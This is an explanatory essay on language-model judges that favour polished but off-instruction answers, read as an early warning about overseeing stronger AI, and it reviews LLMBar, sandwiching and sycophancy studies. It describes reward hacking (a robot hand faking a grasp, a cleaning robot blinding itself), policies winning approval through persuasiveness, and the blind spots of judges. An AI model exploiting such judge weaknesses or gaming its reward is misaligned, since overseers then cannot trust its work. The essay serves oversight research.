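# Judges that prefer polished, non-compliant answers as a warning for overseeing stronger AI models

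## How models are judged, and the argument from judges' errors

Developers of AI language models increasingly use other language models to judge their models' answers. Suppose the instruction is to write one question that a teacher could ask a class about why leaves change colour in autumn. One answer reads, "Why do you think the leaves on a maple turn red before they fall?" It is a little dull, but it does what the instruction asked. Another answer explains the breakdown of chlorophyll in three paragraphs with headings, but contains no question for the class. A judge should pick the first answer, but researchers have repeatedly found that models pick the more polished one. Some people who work on AI safety see this mistake as a small, early case of a larger problem, in which AI models become more capable than whoever checks them and the checkers may no longer be able to tell good work from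 convincing work.

### Judges, policies and reward models

A *judge* here is a language model that scores an answer or chooses the better of two. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), distinguishes pointwise judging, which scores a single answer, from pairwise judging, which picks the better of two, and listwise judging, which ranks many. These formats can give conflicting results. For example, a judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when comparing them side by side. Developers use model judges despite this inconsistency because human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare a text with a reference text, often miss coherence and creativity.

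The verdicts go into rankings of models, where a mistake misplaces a model. They also go into training, where a mistake does more damage because it changes the model. The *policy* is the model whose answers the judge assesses, especially one that developers are training on the judge's verdicts. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces many answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of answer with high rewards more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward by checking the result, but most other tasks offer no such check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how explicit lists of criteria, used mainly for evaluation until about 2023, have since become a source of training rewards for these harder-to-check tasks.

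Learning a reward from someone's preferences predates today's chatbots. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described the technique for simulated robots and video games, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives a short account of the work. To teach a simulated robot a backflip, a person watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked closer to a backflip. The algorithm then searched for a reward function that best explained those choices, meaning one that gives the chosen clip a higher total reward than the other. The policy trained on that function while the person kept comparing clips. The backflip required about 900 comparisons, which took the person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience for the policy. A model fitted to preferences in this way is called a *reward model*. For a language model, it takes an instruction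 and an answer and outputs a score. More recently, developers have also had a judge supply the reward directly, which is called "reinforcement learning from AI feedback".

In the same experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed this case by adding lines to the picture that helped the evaluators judge depth. A year earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described this type of failure as *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task better. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and switches off its own vision.

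Where answers are simply right or wrong, two rates describe a judge. The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Neither means much alone, since a judge that accepts everything has a perfect true-positive rate. Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, 60 of them correct, and the judge accepts 54 of the correct ones and 10 of the 40 wrong ones. Its true-positive rate is 90%, its false-positive rate is 25%, and about one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that accepting a wrong answer in training pushes the policy towards bad work, while rejecting a good one mostly withholds a reward.

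A judge's false-positive rate also depends on the wrong answers it is given. If the policy's wrong answers become more convincing, the same judge might accept 20 of the 40 in this example instead of 10.

### Why the supervisor is expected to be the weaker party

*Scalable oversight* is the usual name for methods meant to let people or weaker models supervise models more capable than themselves. Amodei and colleagues first used the phrase for objectives that are impractical to evaluate often. In their example, a cleaning robot should throw out stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones, and it cannot ask its owner about every item. The owner knows the right answer but lacks the time to give it. By the time Bowman, Hyun and colleagues wrote *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), the problem had become people's limited ability, since the systems they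 supervise may outperform them at most of the skills a task requires. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe the common picture as a weak but "aligned" (well-intentioned) judge evaluating a powerful system that is not yet trusted.

If AI keeps improving, human supervisors will become weaker than the models they judge. It is less obvious that a model judge would be weaker, because a developer could use its best model as the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, suggests that it is natural for developers to train each new generation of models with the previous generation as judge. The older model already exists, and its developers have had time to learn its faults. A judge also has to read a very large number of answers during training, which favours a small model that needs little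 compute. The *policy–judge gap*, the difference in ability on the task between the model being trained (the policy) and its judge, can also emerge during a single training run. In the study's mathematics experiments, the policy began slightly behind its frozen judge and soon overtook it.

A supervisor who is worse at producing answers is not necessarily worse at checking them. Someone who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed one in a minute. Much of the disagreement among researchers in this area is about how far this asymmetry extends and to which tasks.

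### Early statements of the worry

Paul Christiano, who had worked on the 2017 preference experiments, gave the best-known early account of this worry in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out *whether* to vote for Alice has no such signal to learn from, because the result that matters is the kind of society Bob ends up with. The essay credits Wei Dai with this contrast between persuading a person, which is easy to measure over a short time, and helping that person find the truth, which is hard to measure. People already pursue easily measured goals more successfully, and machine learning would widen the difference because it can try a vast number of strategies and keep whatever scores well. Christiano expects that people would patch their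 measures for a while, until the patching itself became too complicated for human reasoning.

The second half of that essay concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. The argument about judges draws only on the first half, so it assumes that convincing answers earn reward, but not that a model intends to deceive.

In the discussion beneath the essay, Christiano was less pessimistic than the title suggests. He thought the median outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought that most routes to faking good results pass through clumsy intermediate stages, which a weaker AI could notice and mark down, although he expected this protection to fail eventually. His point about intermediate stages counts against the argument below, because if a judge catches a policy's first crude attempts at fooling it, training may never reach the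 skilful ones.

Two years later, Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed practising on the models of the day. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on a great deal of medical text, but it answered questions about symptoms roughly as a random internet user might. The problem was how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had. Health advice has no objective score to train on, unlike Go, where wins and losses remain a reliable signal even when no human player understands the program's moves.

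Cotra's remedy was "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get expert-level work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check how well they did only at the end. For example, people who cannot program might oversee a model that writes code. One commenter on the essay predicted that the most likely failure of any such scheme was getting something "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". The commenter compared this to a business owner who cannot properly assess a contract drafted by a lawyer, a problem that centuries of practice have not solved. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, but said the most impressive results would come from going beyond plain human feedback.

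Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, tested sandwiching in an experiment. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection modelled on school, university and professional exams. The other came from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for the QuALITY questions, too little time to read the whole story. Five people worked on each set, and the researchers left out one from each group who had outscored the model without help. The average scores were as follows.

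| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and model together beat either one alone by a good margin, which the researchers took as encouraging. But they also found that participants sometimes accepted false claims because the model made them sound confident and plausible, and the participants lacked the knowledge to check. When the participants' combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, an advantage that a supervisor of a model that knows more than any expert would never have.

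Recchia and colleagues have since reanalysed the transcripts and doubt that the MMLU gain had much to do with oversight. Conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter (4.5 human turns on average, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest where the participant had asked the model nothing. They suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. The turn counts are inconclusive, since people would also talk longer over harder questions, but a simple calculation makes the suspicion look reasonable. If each person either knew an answer or guessed among four options, an unaided score of 57.2% means they knew about 43% of the answers. If they accepted the model's answer on the other 57%, and the model was right on those as often as it was overall, they would score about 76%, close to the measured 75.4%.

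The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, a few points below what people achieved. In that task, they could check the model's claims by asking for a quotation and looking for it in the story. On MMLU, a person who defers to the model whenever in doubt has a false-positive rate of 100% on the questions where oversight would be useful. A more capable model would raise the joint score without making the person any better at catching its mistakes.

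### The argument in five steps

Elasky and colleagues give a compact modern version of the worry. Pay an expert according to how good the answer looks to a non-expert, and the expert's incentive is to be as persuasive as possible to the non-expert. On small tasks persuasiveness and quality may go together. They drift apart as the work gets bigger and the non-expert runs short of time and attention. The argument from judges' errors joins this worry to what researchers have seen in present-day judges:

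1. Judges often prefer a polished answer that ignores the instruction (an *off-instruction answer*) to a plain one that obeys it.
2. They do so because they take *polish*, meaning surface quality such as tone, format, fluency and detail, as evidence that an answer is good, in place of checking whether it is.
3. Training a policy against a judge selects for whatever wins the judge's approval.
4. As policies pull ahead of their judges, convincing errors become harder to catch.
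5. No available way of judging repairs this.

The conclusion is that more capable policies will win oversight by *persuasiveness*, the power to gain a judge's approval whatever an answer's merits.

Of these claims, only the preference for polished answers that don't follow the instruction is an observation. The main evidence comes from LLMBar, a test that Zeng, Yu and colleagues presented in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). Several judges did worse than chance on pairs of answers built to mislead them, and the researchers warned that careless judging could advance models that are good at mimicking helpful assistants. The claim that judges use polish instead of checking the answers is one possible explanation for this preference. A judge might also misread the instruction, or notice the departure from it and decide that the richer answer is more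 useful anyway.

Reinforcement learning is designed to increase whatever behavior earns reward. Whether this does harm depends on whether the policy more easily learns to give better answers or to exploit the judge's blind spots, which can vary by task and judge. Researchers have observed the harmful outcome with the robot hand and in language models.

The claim that convincing errors become harder to catch as policies move ahead of their judges is a prediction. Researchers can partly test it today by pairing stronger policies with weaker judges on tasks with known answers, but they can only extrapolate to the most important case, a policy ahead of every available checker. The claim that no way of judging fixes the problem is the most vulnerable of the five. It covers stronger judges, itemised criteria of the sort that Chen and colleagues survey, and debate, in which two models argue against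 each other before a judge. One reliable method would refute the claim, and repeated failures can't prove it because an untried method might still work.

The steps also depend on one another less than the numbering implies. A judge with no weakness for polish could have some other weakness that training could exploit, so the later steps might hold even if the earlier ones stopped being true. The earlier steps could also hold while the later ones fail. In the autumn leaves example, the judge can find the mistake by comparing the answer with the instruction and seeing that there is no question for the class. In the feared case, even a careful judge cannot detect the error because it lacks the necessary knowledge. It can then rely only on *plausibility*, how correct an answer looks to a judge that has not checked it. People disagree about whether judges' errors in the first case are evidence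 about the second.

The *precursor reading* is that judges' current bias has the same cause as the feared failure of oversight and will persist or grow as models improve. The *artifact reading* is that the bias comes from weak judges and hand-picked test cases and will fade as judges get better.

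## The test that showed judges preferring polish to compliance

Before LLMBar, researchers mostly tested judges on randomly sampled pairs of answers and used hired annotators' choices as the standard. Many of those choices were a matter of taste. In one existing collection, an instruction asked for a yes-or-no question, and "Did you have lunch today?" was labeled better than "Did you attend the meeting?" Human annotators agreed with each other on only 66% of pairs in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, two such collections, where chance would give 50%. A judge that disagrees with labels like these is not necessarily wrong. Zeng and colleagues wanted pairs with a right choice, so in each LLMBar pair one answer follows the instruction and the other does not.

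### Building the pairs

LLMBar has 419 pairs, including 100 "natural" pairs from existing collections. The name is slightly inaccurate, because the researchers checked each candidate pair, discarded those without a clear winner and rewrote others. For example, one instruction asked for an inverted version of "The trees were covered with snow", which could mean negating the sentence or reordering it. The researchers reworded the instruction to ask for a syntactic inversion and corrected one of the answers to "Covered with snow were the trees."

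The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning that the researchers built them to mislead a judge. They produced candidates in four ways.

The largest group, called Neighbor, has 134 pairs. It starts from an instruction *I* in a collection *D*. A language model turns every instruction into a list of numbers, in such a way that instructions with similar meanings get similar lists, and sim(*I*, *I″*) measures how closely two of these lists point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). The researchers then pick a neighbouring instruction *I′*:

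*I′* = arg max sim(*I*, *I″*), over all *I″* in *D* with sim(*I*, *I″*) < ε

*I′* is the instruction most similar to *I* among those whose similarity to *I* stays below a threshold ε. Without the threshold, the search could return a paraphrase of *I*, and a good answer to a paraphrase is also a good answer to *I*. A weak model, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, answers *I*. The competing answer comes from a stronger source (an OpenAI model or a person, depending on the collection), but it answers *I′* instead of *I*.

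In one pair, the instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, and the compliant answer is "96". The neighbouring instruction is to explain how to calculate the surface area of a cube, so the off-instruction answer is a short explanation that ends with the formula 6*s*².

For the 92 pairs called GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. GPT-4 usually just swapped a phrase. For example, it changed "What does the phrase 'smaller fish to fry' mean?" to a question about bigger fish, which ChatGPT answered correctly. For the 47 GPTOut pairs, GPT-4 received the original instruction and had to write an answer that looked right but was unhelpful or wrong. The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs, called Manual, themselves. In one, the question is what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The compliant answer is "There was an independence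 referendum." The other is a paragraph on the region's location, culture and independence movement that never mentions the referendum.

The next stage was *adversarial filtering*, which keeps only the test cases that a chosen model gets wrong. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared the answers in each candidate pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts. If most of the eight were right, the researchers discarded the pair. They then checked and edited the remaining pairs by hand. In the cube example, they changed LLaMA-7B's answer from 144 to 96 after the filter had run. When the ChatGPT judges saw that pair, neither answer gave the right number and the formula was arguably more useful, so in this case at least, their choice, which got the pair into the test, was reasonable.

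To check whether the right choices were clear, two of the paper's authors who had not helped select the pairs labelled a sample of 80. They agreed with each other on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs (95%) and 18 of 20 natural ones (90%). The 95% serves as the human benchmark, but it comes from a small sample labelled by experts who knew what the test was about. Other readers might do worse, and the researchers note that people are also often drawn to the more engaging answer.

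### How the judges scored

Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order, and its score is the average. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore gets exactly 50%. A score well below 50% means the judge prefers answers that don't follow the instructions.

The plain prompt asked only which answer was better for the instruction. The best prompt added three things:

- Some rules told the judge to put precise execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail, and to mark down answers containing more or less than the instruction asked for.
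- The judge wrote up to three questions suited to the instruction, such as whether an answer gives exactly three health tips.
- The judge wrote its own answer to use as a reference.

The table shows the percentage of correct choices with the plain prompt and then with the best one.

| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 → 96.0 | 64.2 → 85.4 | 76.6 → 89.7 | 76.6 → 72.3 | 75.0 → 83.7 | 73.1 → 82.8 |
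| PaLM 2 | 82.0 → 86.5 | 51.1 → 69.8 | 66.8 → 77.2 | 62.8 → 63.8 | 62.0 → 67.4 | 60.7 → 69.5 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77.0 → 76.0 | 19.0 → 35.8 | 25.5 → 34.8 | 55.3 → 59.6 | 30.4 → 43.5 | 32.6 → 43.4 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 → 82.5 | 17.9 → 38.1 | 29.3 → 35.9 | 43.6 → 38.3 | 37.0 → 43.5 | 32.0 → 38.9 |

The adversarial average gives the four groups equal weight. If every pair counted equally, GPT-4's score with the plain prompt would fall to about 71%, because it did worst on the largest group.

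A fifth judge, Falcon, scored 47.6% on the adversarial pairs with the plain prompt, but mostly because it chose answers by their position. It picked the same answer in both orders for only about 40% of the pairs. The AlpacaFarm reward model trained on preferences from language models scored 31.1%, and the one trained on human preferences scored 38.0%, both worse than chance. If a policy in training produced pairs like these, either reward model would usually give the higher reward to the wrong answer.

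The rules alone raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73.1% to 80.8%, which is most of its improvement. This suggests that some of its errors with the plain prompt came from misunderstanding the criteria, not simply from overlooking the instruction. The same rules did not help ChatGPT, which went from 32.0% to 30.6%, so a misunderstanding of the criteria is a less likely explanation for its errors.

The improvement is also uneven across the groups. With the best prompt, all four judges did much better on the Neighbor pairs, where comparing the answer with the instruction is enough to find the fault. They hardly changed on GPTOut, where GPT-4 had tried to write a misleading answer to the right question. This may mean that better prompts help judges against answers to the wrong question but not against deliberately misleading ones. The evidence is weak, though, because GPTOut has only 47 pairs and some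 of its labels are debatable. For the instruction "Make up a nickname for me," the researchers favour an answer that first asks the user for an interesting fact over one that offers the nickname "Nickname", which is feeble but does follow the instruction.

Later researchers have written more specific prompts. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a checklist for the Neighbor pairs, which has the judge confirm that an answer solves "the stated task, not a similar neighbor". Whoever writes such a checklist has to know which mistake to expect.

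### When reasoning made GPT-4 worse

Zeng and colleagues also asked judges to explain their reasoning before choosing. GPT-4's score on the adversarial pairs fell from 80.8% with the rules alone to 76.6% when it also reasoned first. The researchers read the explanations and found that they often leaned even more heavily towards the answer with better surface quality. A judge that praises an answer's detail and structure in its explanation may then be more likely to choose that answer.

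Reasoning lowered PaLM 2's score from 65.2% to 55.1% but raised ChatGPT's and Llama 2's by two or three points. PaLM 2 also became much less consistent when the order of the answers was swapped, so much of its drop may come from a bias toward position rather than polish. More recent models seem to behave differently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that a reasoning prompt was the best strategy on LLMBar for three of five judges.

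### Harder cases

The researchers also built smaller sets outside the 419 pairs, and one of these isolates the judge's attention to the instruction better than the main test does. They took pairs with one helpful and one unhelpful answer, then added a request for an *unhelpful* response to the instruction. This made the unhelpful answer the correct choice without changing the polish of either answer. With the rules in its prompt, Llama 2 was right 99.2% of the time without the added request and 5.9% of the time with it. It was picking the same answer almost regardless of the instruction. GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 100% to 97.5%.

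The request is odd, and developers train chat models to be helpful, so Llama 2 may have resisted it rather than overlooked it. Even so, the result is hard to attribute to a difference in quality between the answers.

Another set asked for responses that met a constraint, such as having exactly 23 words or not using the letter "f". The instruction said that meeting the constraint mattered more than anything else. GPT-4 chose correctly 46.6% of the time with the rules and only 55.6% with the best prompt. A third set asked for additions in base 9, where the wrong answer was presented as base 9 but worked out in base 10. GPT-4's accuracy on this set rose from 21.3% with the rules to 93.5% with the best prompt. Both kinds of error are checkable in principle, but the best prompt helped far more with the base 9 additions than with the constraints.

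### What a filtered test can show

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman points out that if a model makes any errors, researchers can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly on that test, whatever their general ability, so researchers can learn very little from absolute scores about how capable a model is.

Experiments with older language models show how large the effect can be. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered four tests with each of 18 models. On one test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models originally scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. A model generally fell in the rankings when the researchers used it as the filter. Filtering also tended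 to keep questions on which human annotators disagreed, though hand-checking should have removed many such questions from LLMBar.

ChatGPT's 32.0% therefore largely reflects the filtering, because the researchers discarded candidates that ChatGPT mostly got right. GPT-4's score is more informative because GPT-4 was not used to filter the pairs. But pairs that fool ChatGPT are likely to be harder than average for other judges too, so GPT-4's error rate of 26.9% probably overstates how often it would fail on unfiltered pairs of the same kind. Zeng and colleagues do not report how many candidates they discarded, so the unfiltered rate cannot be calculated.

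*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) suggests that finding answers of this sort does not take an extraordinary search. It adapted the GPTInst method, along with another that asked models for specific errors, to produce training data for judges. Removing badly generated candidates and those that two fairly weak judges both got right cut the pool by about 60%. At least one of the two judges got each of the remaining 40% wrong. Llama 2 and the reward model trained on human preferences also did worse than chance on LLMBar. ChatGPT was the filter for that test and neither of these models was, so they must share some weakness with ChatGPT.

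That weakness may partly be a preference for long answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, found that always picking the shorter answer scores about 80% on the adversarial pairs, better than GPT-4 did with the plain prompt. The 50 open-weight judges they tested averaged 45.6%. Compliant answers in LLMBar tend to be short, so a judge could fail badly just by favouring long ones, whatever their tone or format. The rule against answers that contain more than the instruction asked for may also raise a judge's score by pushing it towards short answers, without making it any better at checking them.

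But length does not fully explain the result, since the same 50 judges still averaged only 48.2%, no better than guessing, on a subset of pairs balanced for length. Format also matters. In one comparison in *Judging the Judges*, people preferred the answer with markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points) 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

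### Wrong answers that nobody wrote to persuade

The argument about overseeing stronger models concerns answers that win approval by being convincing, but most of the losing answers in LLMBar are honest attempts to answer a different question. These answers come from the Neighbor and GPTInst groups, which make up 226 of the 319 adversarial pairs (71%). They look good mainly because they are good answers to that other question. The scores therefore show that judges can miss an answer's failure to address the task, but they don't measure how well judges resist answers designed to win them over.

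GPTOut was the only group in which a model was asked to write misleading answers, and GPT-4 was bad at it. Most of its answers were either correct or obviously wrong. When the researchers asked it to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, it wrote that the number 4 was "playing a game of hide and seek in the fraction". Park and colleagues had similar trouble with a later version of GPT-4. They first asked it for wrong answers that would exploit particular biases in judges, but could not get the difficulty they wanted. Asking for particular kinds of error worked better.

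These failures resemble the clumsy intermediate stage that Paul Christiano thought might protect overseers for a while. A judge could easily mark down the answer about hide and seek. However, a model's failure to write something on request is weak evidence about what training could produce, since a model can learn to mislead a judge without intending to. A more capable model might also be better at the task GPT-4 failed.

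### How much the weakness costs

Even taken at face value, GPT-4's score on the adversarial pairs is not its overall error rate. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 was wrong on 6.5% of the natural pairs and 26.9% of the adversarial ones. If a share *p* of the pairs it judges are of the adversarial kind, its overall error rate is

6.5% × (1 − *p*) + 26.9% × *p*.

| Share of adversarial pairs | Overall error rate | Share of all errors that come from adversarial pairs |
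|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.7% | 4% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 31% |
| 50% | 16.7% | 81% |

At 1%, the weakness hardly matters, and a developer would improve the judge more by fixing its other mistakes, but at 50% it is the main problem. These figures are only illustrative. Filtering probably makes the 26.9% too high for everyday pairs of the adversarial kind, while 6.5% may be too low for ordinary use because the researchers edited the natural pairs to have a clear winner. Training can also involve ranking many answers of varying quality, whereas older tests only compare two. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tries to address this limitation.

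The value of *p* depends on how often policies produce polished off-instruction answers alongside plain compliant ones. LLMBar cannot be used to estimate it, because the researchers chose how many adversarial pairs to include. *p* can also change. If training on a judge's verdicts made polished off-instruction answers more common and raised *p* from 1% to 50%, the same judge would make about two and a half times as many mistakes without having become any worse at judging.

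## Overlooking, being unable to check, and being talked round

LLMBar's scores show that judges often choose polished off-instruction answers, but not why. The argument's second step, that judges go by polish instead of checking, could describe several problems. A tired teacher may give an essay a high mark for its confident prose and fail to notice that it answers last year's question, a mistake that a night's sleep would probably prevent. If she has to mark an essay in a language she barely reads, she has little to go on except length and neatness, and rest won't help. A pupil without a good case may also talk her into raising a mark.

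### Defining the failures

For each wrong verdict, there is a point that should have decided the outcome, such as whether an answer contains a question for the class or whether the fourth line of a proof follows from the third.

In *overlooking*, the judge can settle that point but bases its verdict on something else. To test for this, someone can ask about the point separately, without giving the judge new information. For example, a judge overlooked the fault if it prefers the three paragraphs on chlorophyll but correctly answers "no" when asked whether they contain a question for the class. The term covers both a judge that never checked for the fault and one that detected it but gave it no weight.

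*Inability to check* means that the judge gets the deciding point wrong, or can only guess, even when asked about it separately and given its usual time and tools. The judge then bases its verdict on how plausible the answers seem.

A judge is *talked round* when it would reach the right verdict without a particular argument but reaches the wrong one with it. The argument has to be aimed at the judge, but it can come from the policy, another model or a user. It is not a failure if an argument moves a judge from a wrong verdict to the right one.

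A judge cannot both overlook an error and be unable to check it, but which of the two applies may depend on how much time the judge has. The people in Bowman and colleagues' experiment had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story. With an hour, most of them could have checked what the model told them. A judge can be talked round whether or not it can check the answer, since an argument can sway one that has already done a sum correctly as well as one that doesn't know how to do it.

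### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a user who takes blood thinners asks for headache advice in at most 40 words. One answer keeps to the limit, and the other has 46 words because it warns that ibuprofen could cause bleeding. A judge that notices the extra six words and still prefers the longer answer hasn't overlooked anything, and many people would agree with its choice. That choice would be wrong under LLMBar's rules, which put compliance first, so whether it is an error depends on the standard the judge was supposed to apply.

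One real case is harder to classify. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scored software from 1 to 5. One library had live passwords written into the code and silently discarded every error it encountered while reading data. The judge gave it a 4 and praised the error handling as defensive. Wahi argues that the judge was paying attention, since it looked at the right lines but mistook a hazard for a safety feature. Wahi does not report asking the judge whether discarding errors is dangerous. If it would have said yes, it overlooked the problem; otherwise, it lacked the understanding to check.

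In the same project, rewriting the judge's criteria four times did not improve exact agreement with the reference scores. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This change gave the judge no new information, so some of its earlier errors were probably cases of overlooking. But the judge matched the reference score on five more of the 54 code collections, and a model had supplied 39 of the reference scores. The result also conflicts with LLMBar, where reasoning first made GPT-4 perform worse.

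A judge may also not have been told that compliance comes first. If it then rewards the richer answer, whoever wrote its prompt is at least partly to blame. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote scoring criteria for values such as "social harmony". The criteria for that value rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A judge that follows them will reward falsehoods without committing any of the failures defined above, and the remedy is to write better criteria. Good evidence of overlooking therefore has to come from judges with clear instructions.

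A judge that accepts a fluent proof with one false line has overlooked the error if it would reject that line when asked about it, and is unable to check the line if it would still accept it. The same proof can therefore fall into either category, depending on the judge. *LogicGraph* (2026) has a similar example with a missing line. A model concluded that something was "controlled" from the facts that it was operational and had dispensers, but never cited the rule connecting them. A formal verifier rejected the step, while the language-model judges accepted it, perhaps because they filled in the rule themselves. This looks like overlooking, because a judge can spot the gap just by comparing the step with what it cites. The same kind of gap in a research-level proof might be too hard for the judge to spot.

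*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a case that almost exactly fits the definition of overlooking. GPT-4 could solve a mathematics problem when asked separately, but it misjudged other models' answers to the same problem because those answers misled it.

### Judges with instructions to look only at the format

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, use the term "distracted evaluation" for a judge whose verdict changes because of a feature that has nothing to do with the criterion it has to apply. Let *x* be the instruction, *p* the criterion, *y* an answer, and *y*<sub>f</sub> the same answer with an irrelevant feature *f* added, such as a more assertive tone. If *p*(*y*) = *p*(*y*<sub>f</sub>), so that both versions meet the criterion equally well, a distracted judge is one whose evaluation *R* still differs:

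*R*(*y* | *x*, *p*) ≠ *R*(*y*<sub>f</sub> | *x*, *p*)

The researchers wrote 400 prompts, each with a question and three format requirements that a simple program can check, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. The judges were four open-weight models, two with about 3 billion parameters and two with over 70 billion. The researchers prompted them to assess only the format.

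In one test, both answers met every requirement and differed only in style. When judges scored the answers one at a time (absolute scoring), the two scores matched in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers side by side, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, though the prompt allowed ties. Choosing between two equally compliant answers does little harm in a ranking, but in training it would reward the policy for style.

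A second test is closer to LLMBar. One answer met all three requirements and the other broke one, two or all three. In side-by-side comparisons, the two larger judges usually chose correctly, but their accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers rewrote the non-compliant answer in a more assertive tone, especially if it broke only one or two requirements. Their absolute scores stayed about as accurate as before. The judges could detect the same broken requirements in a plainer answer, so they were able to check. This is strong evidence of overlooking, and neither vague instructions nor missing knowledge explains it well.

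The study's best-known figures are weaker evidence because they come from ordinary chat questions with no checkable right choice, so some of the judges' changes may have been reasonable. The researchers took the answer a judge had rejected and made it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge changed its choice in about 35% of side-by-side comparisons but only 9% of the time with absolute scores. Larger judges showed no clear advantage. Among the Llama models, the one with 3 billion parameters changed 33% of its choices and the one with 70 billion changed 38%. Among the Qwen models, the one with 3 billion changed 38% and the one with 72 billion changed 32%.

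Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, found the same contrast on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. All five judges did better when they scored the answers separately than when they compared them directly, though the gain was 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and only 2 for GPT-4o. On the ordinary pairs, four of the five did better with direct comparison. GPT-4o was right 69% of the time when comparing directly and 52% when scoring separately. Switching to separate scoring would therefore reduce mistakes on adversarial pairs but, for most of these judges, increase them on ordinary pairs.

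The same researchers read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts on LLMBar. In 64 of them, the judge correctly named weaknesses in an answer and then chose it anyway. The count relies on the researchers' reading of the explanations, and in the example they print, a reasonable person could have made the same choice as the judge. The task was to write a witty headline about spinach and intelligence, and the judge preferred "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!" while noting that it might seem exaggerated.

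To fix this, they had the judge comment on each answer separately, then choose between them with both comments in view. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, from 49% to 71%. When it could see both answers while commenting on each, its accuracy rose only to 61%. GPT-4o's accuracy, already 86%, hardly changed. Llama 3.1 had the same information throughout, so it must have made many of its original errors by overlooking problems it was able to detect.

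### Convincing answers about things the judge doesn't know

The best-known early experiment on inability to check concerned *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. They compared answers that simply corrected the user, answers that also explained the correction, and answers that agreed convincingly with the misconception. To make the agreeing answers as strong as possible, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

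The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred answers that agreed with a user's misconception over flat corrections 95% of the time. The flat corrections were short and gave no details, so a general preference for fuller answers could explain this result. Corrections that included an explanation are a fairer comparison. The reward model usually preferred these, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the agreeing answer 45% of the time.

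The "hardest" misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true. If the reward model had the same misconceptions, which seems likely but is not certain, it could not tell that the polished answer was wrong.

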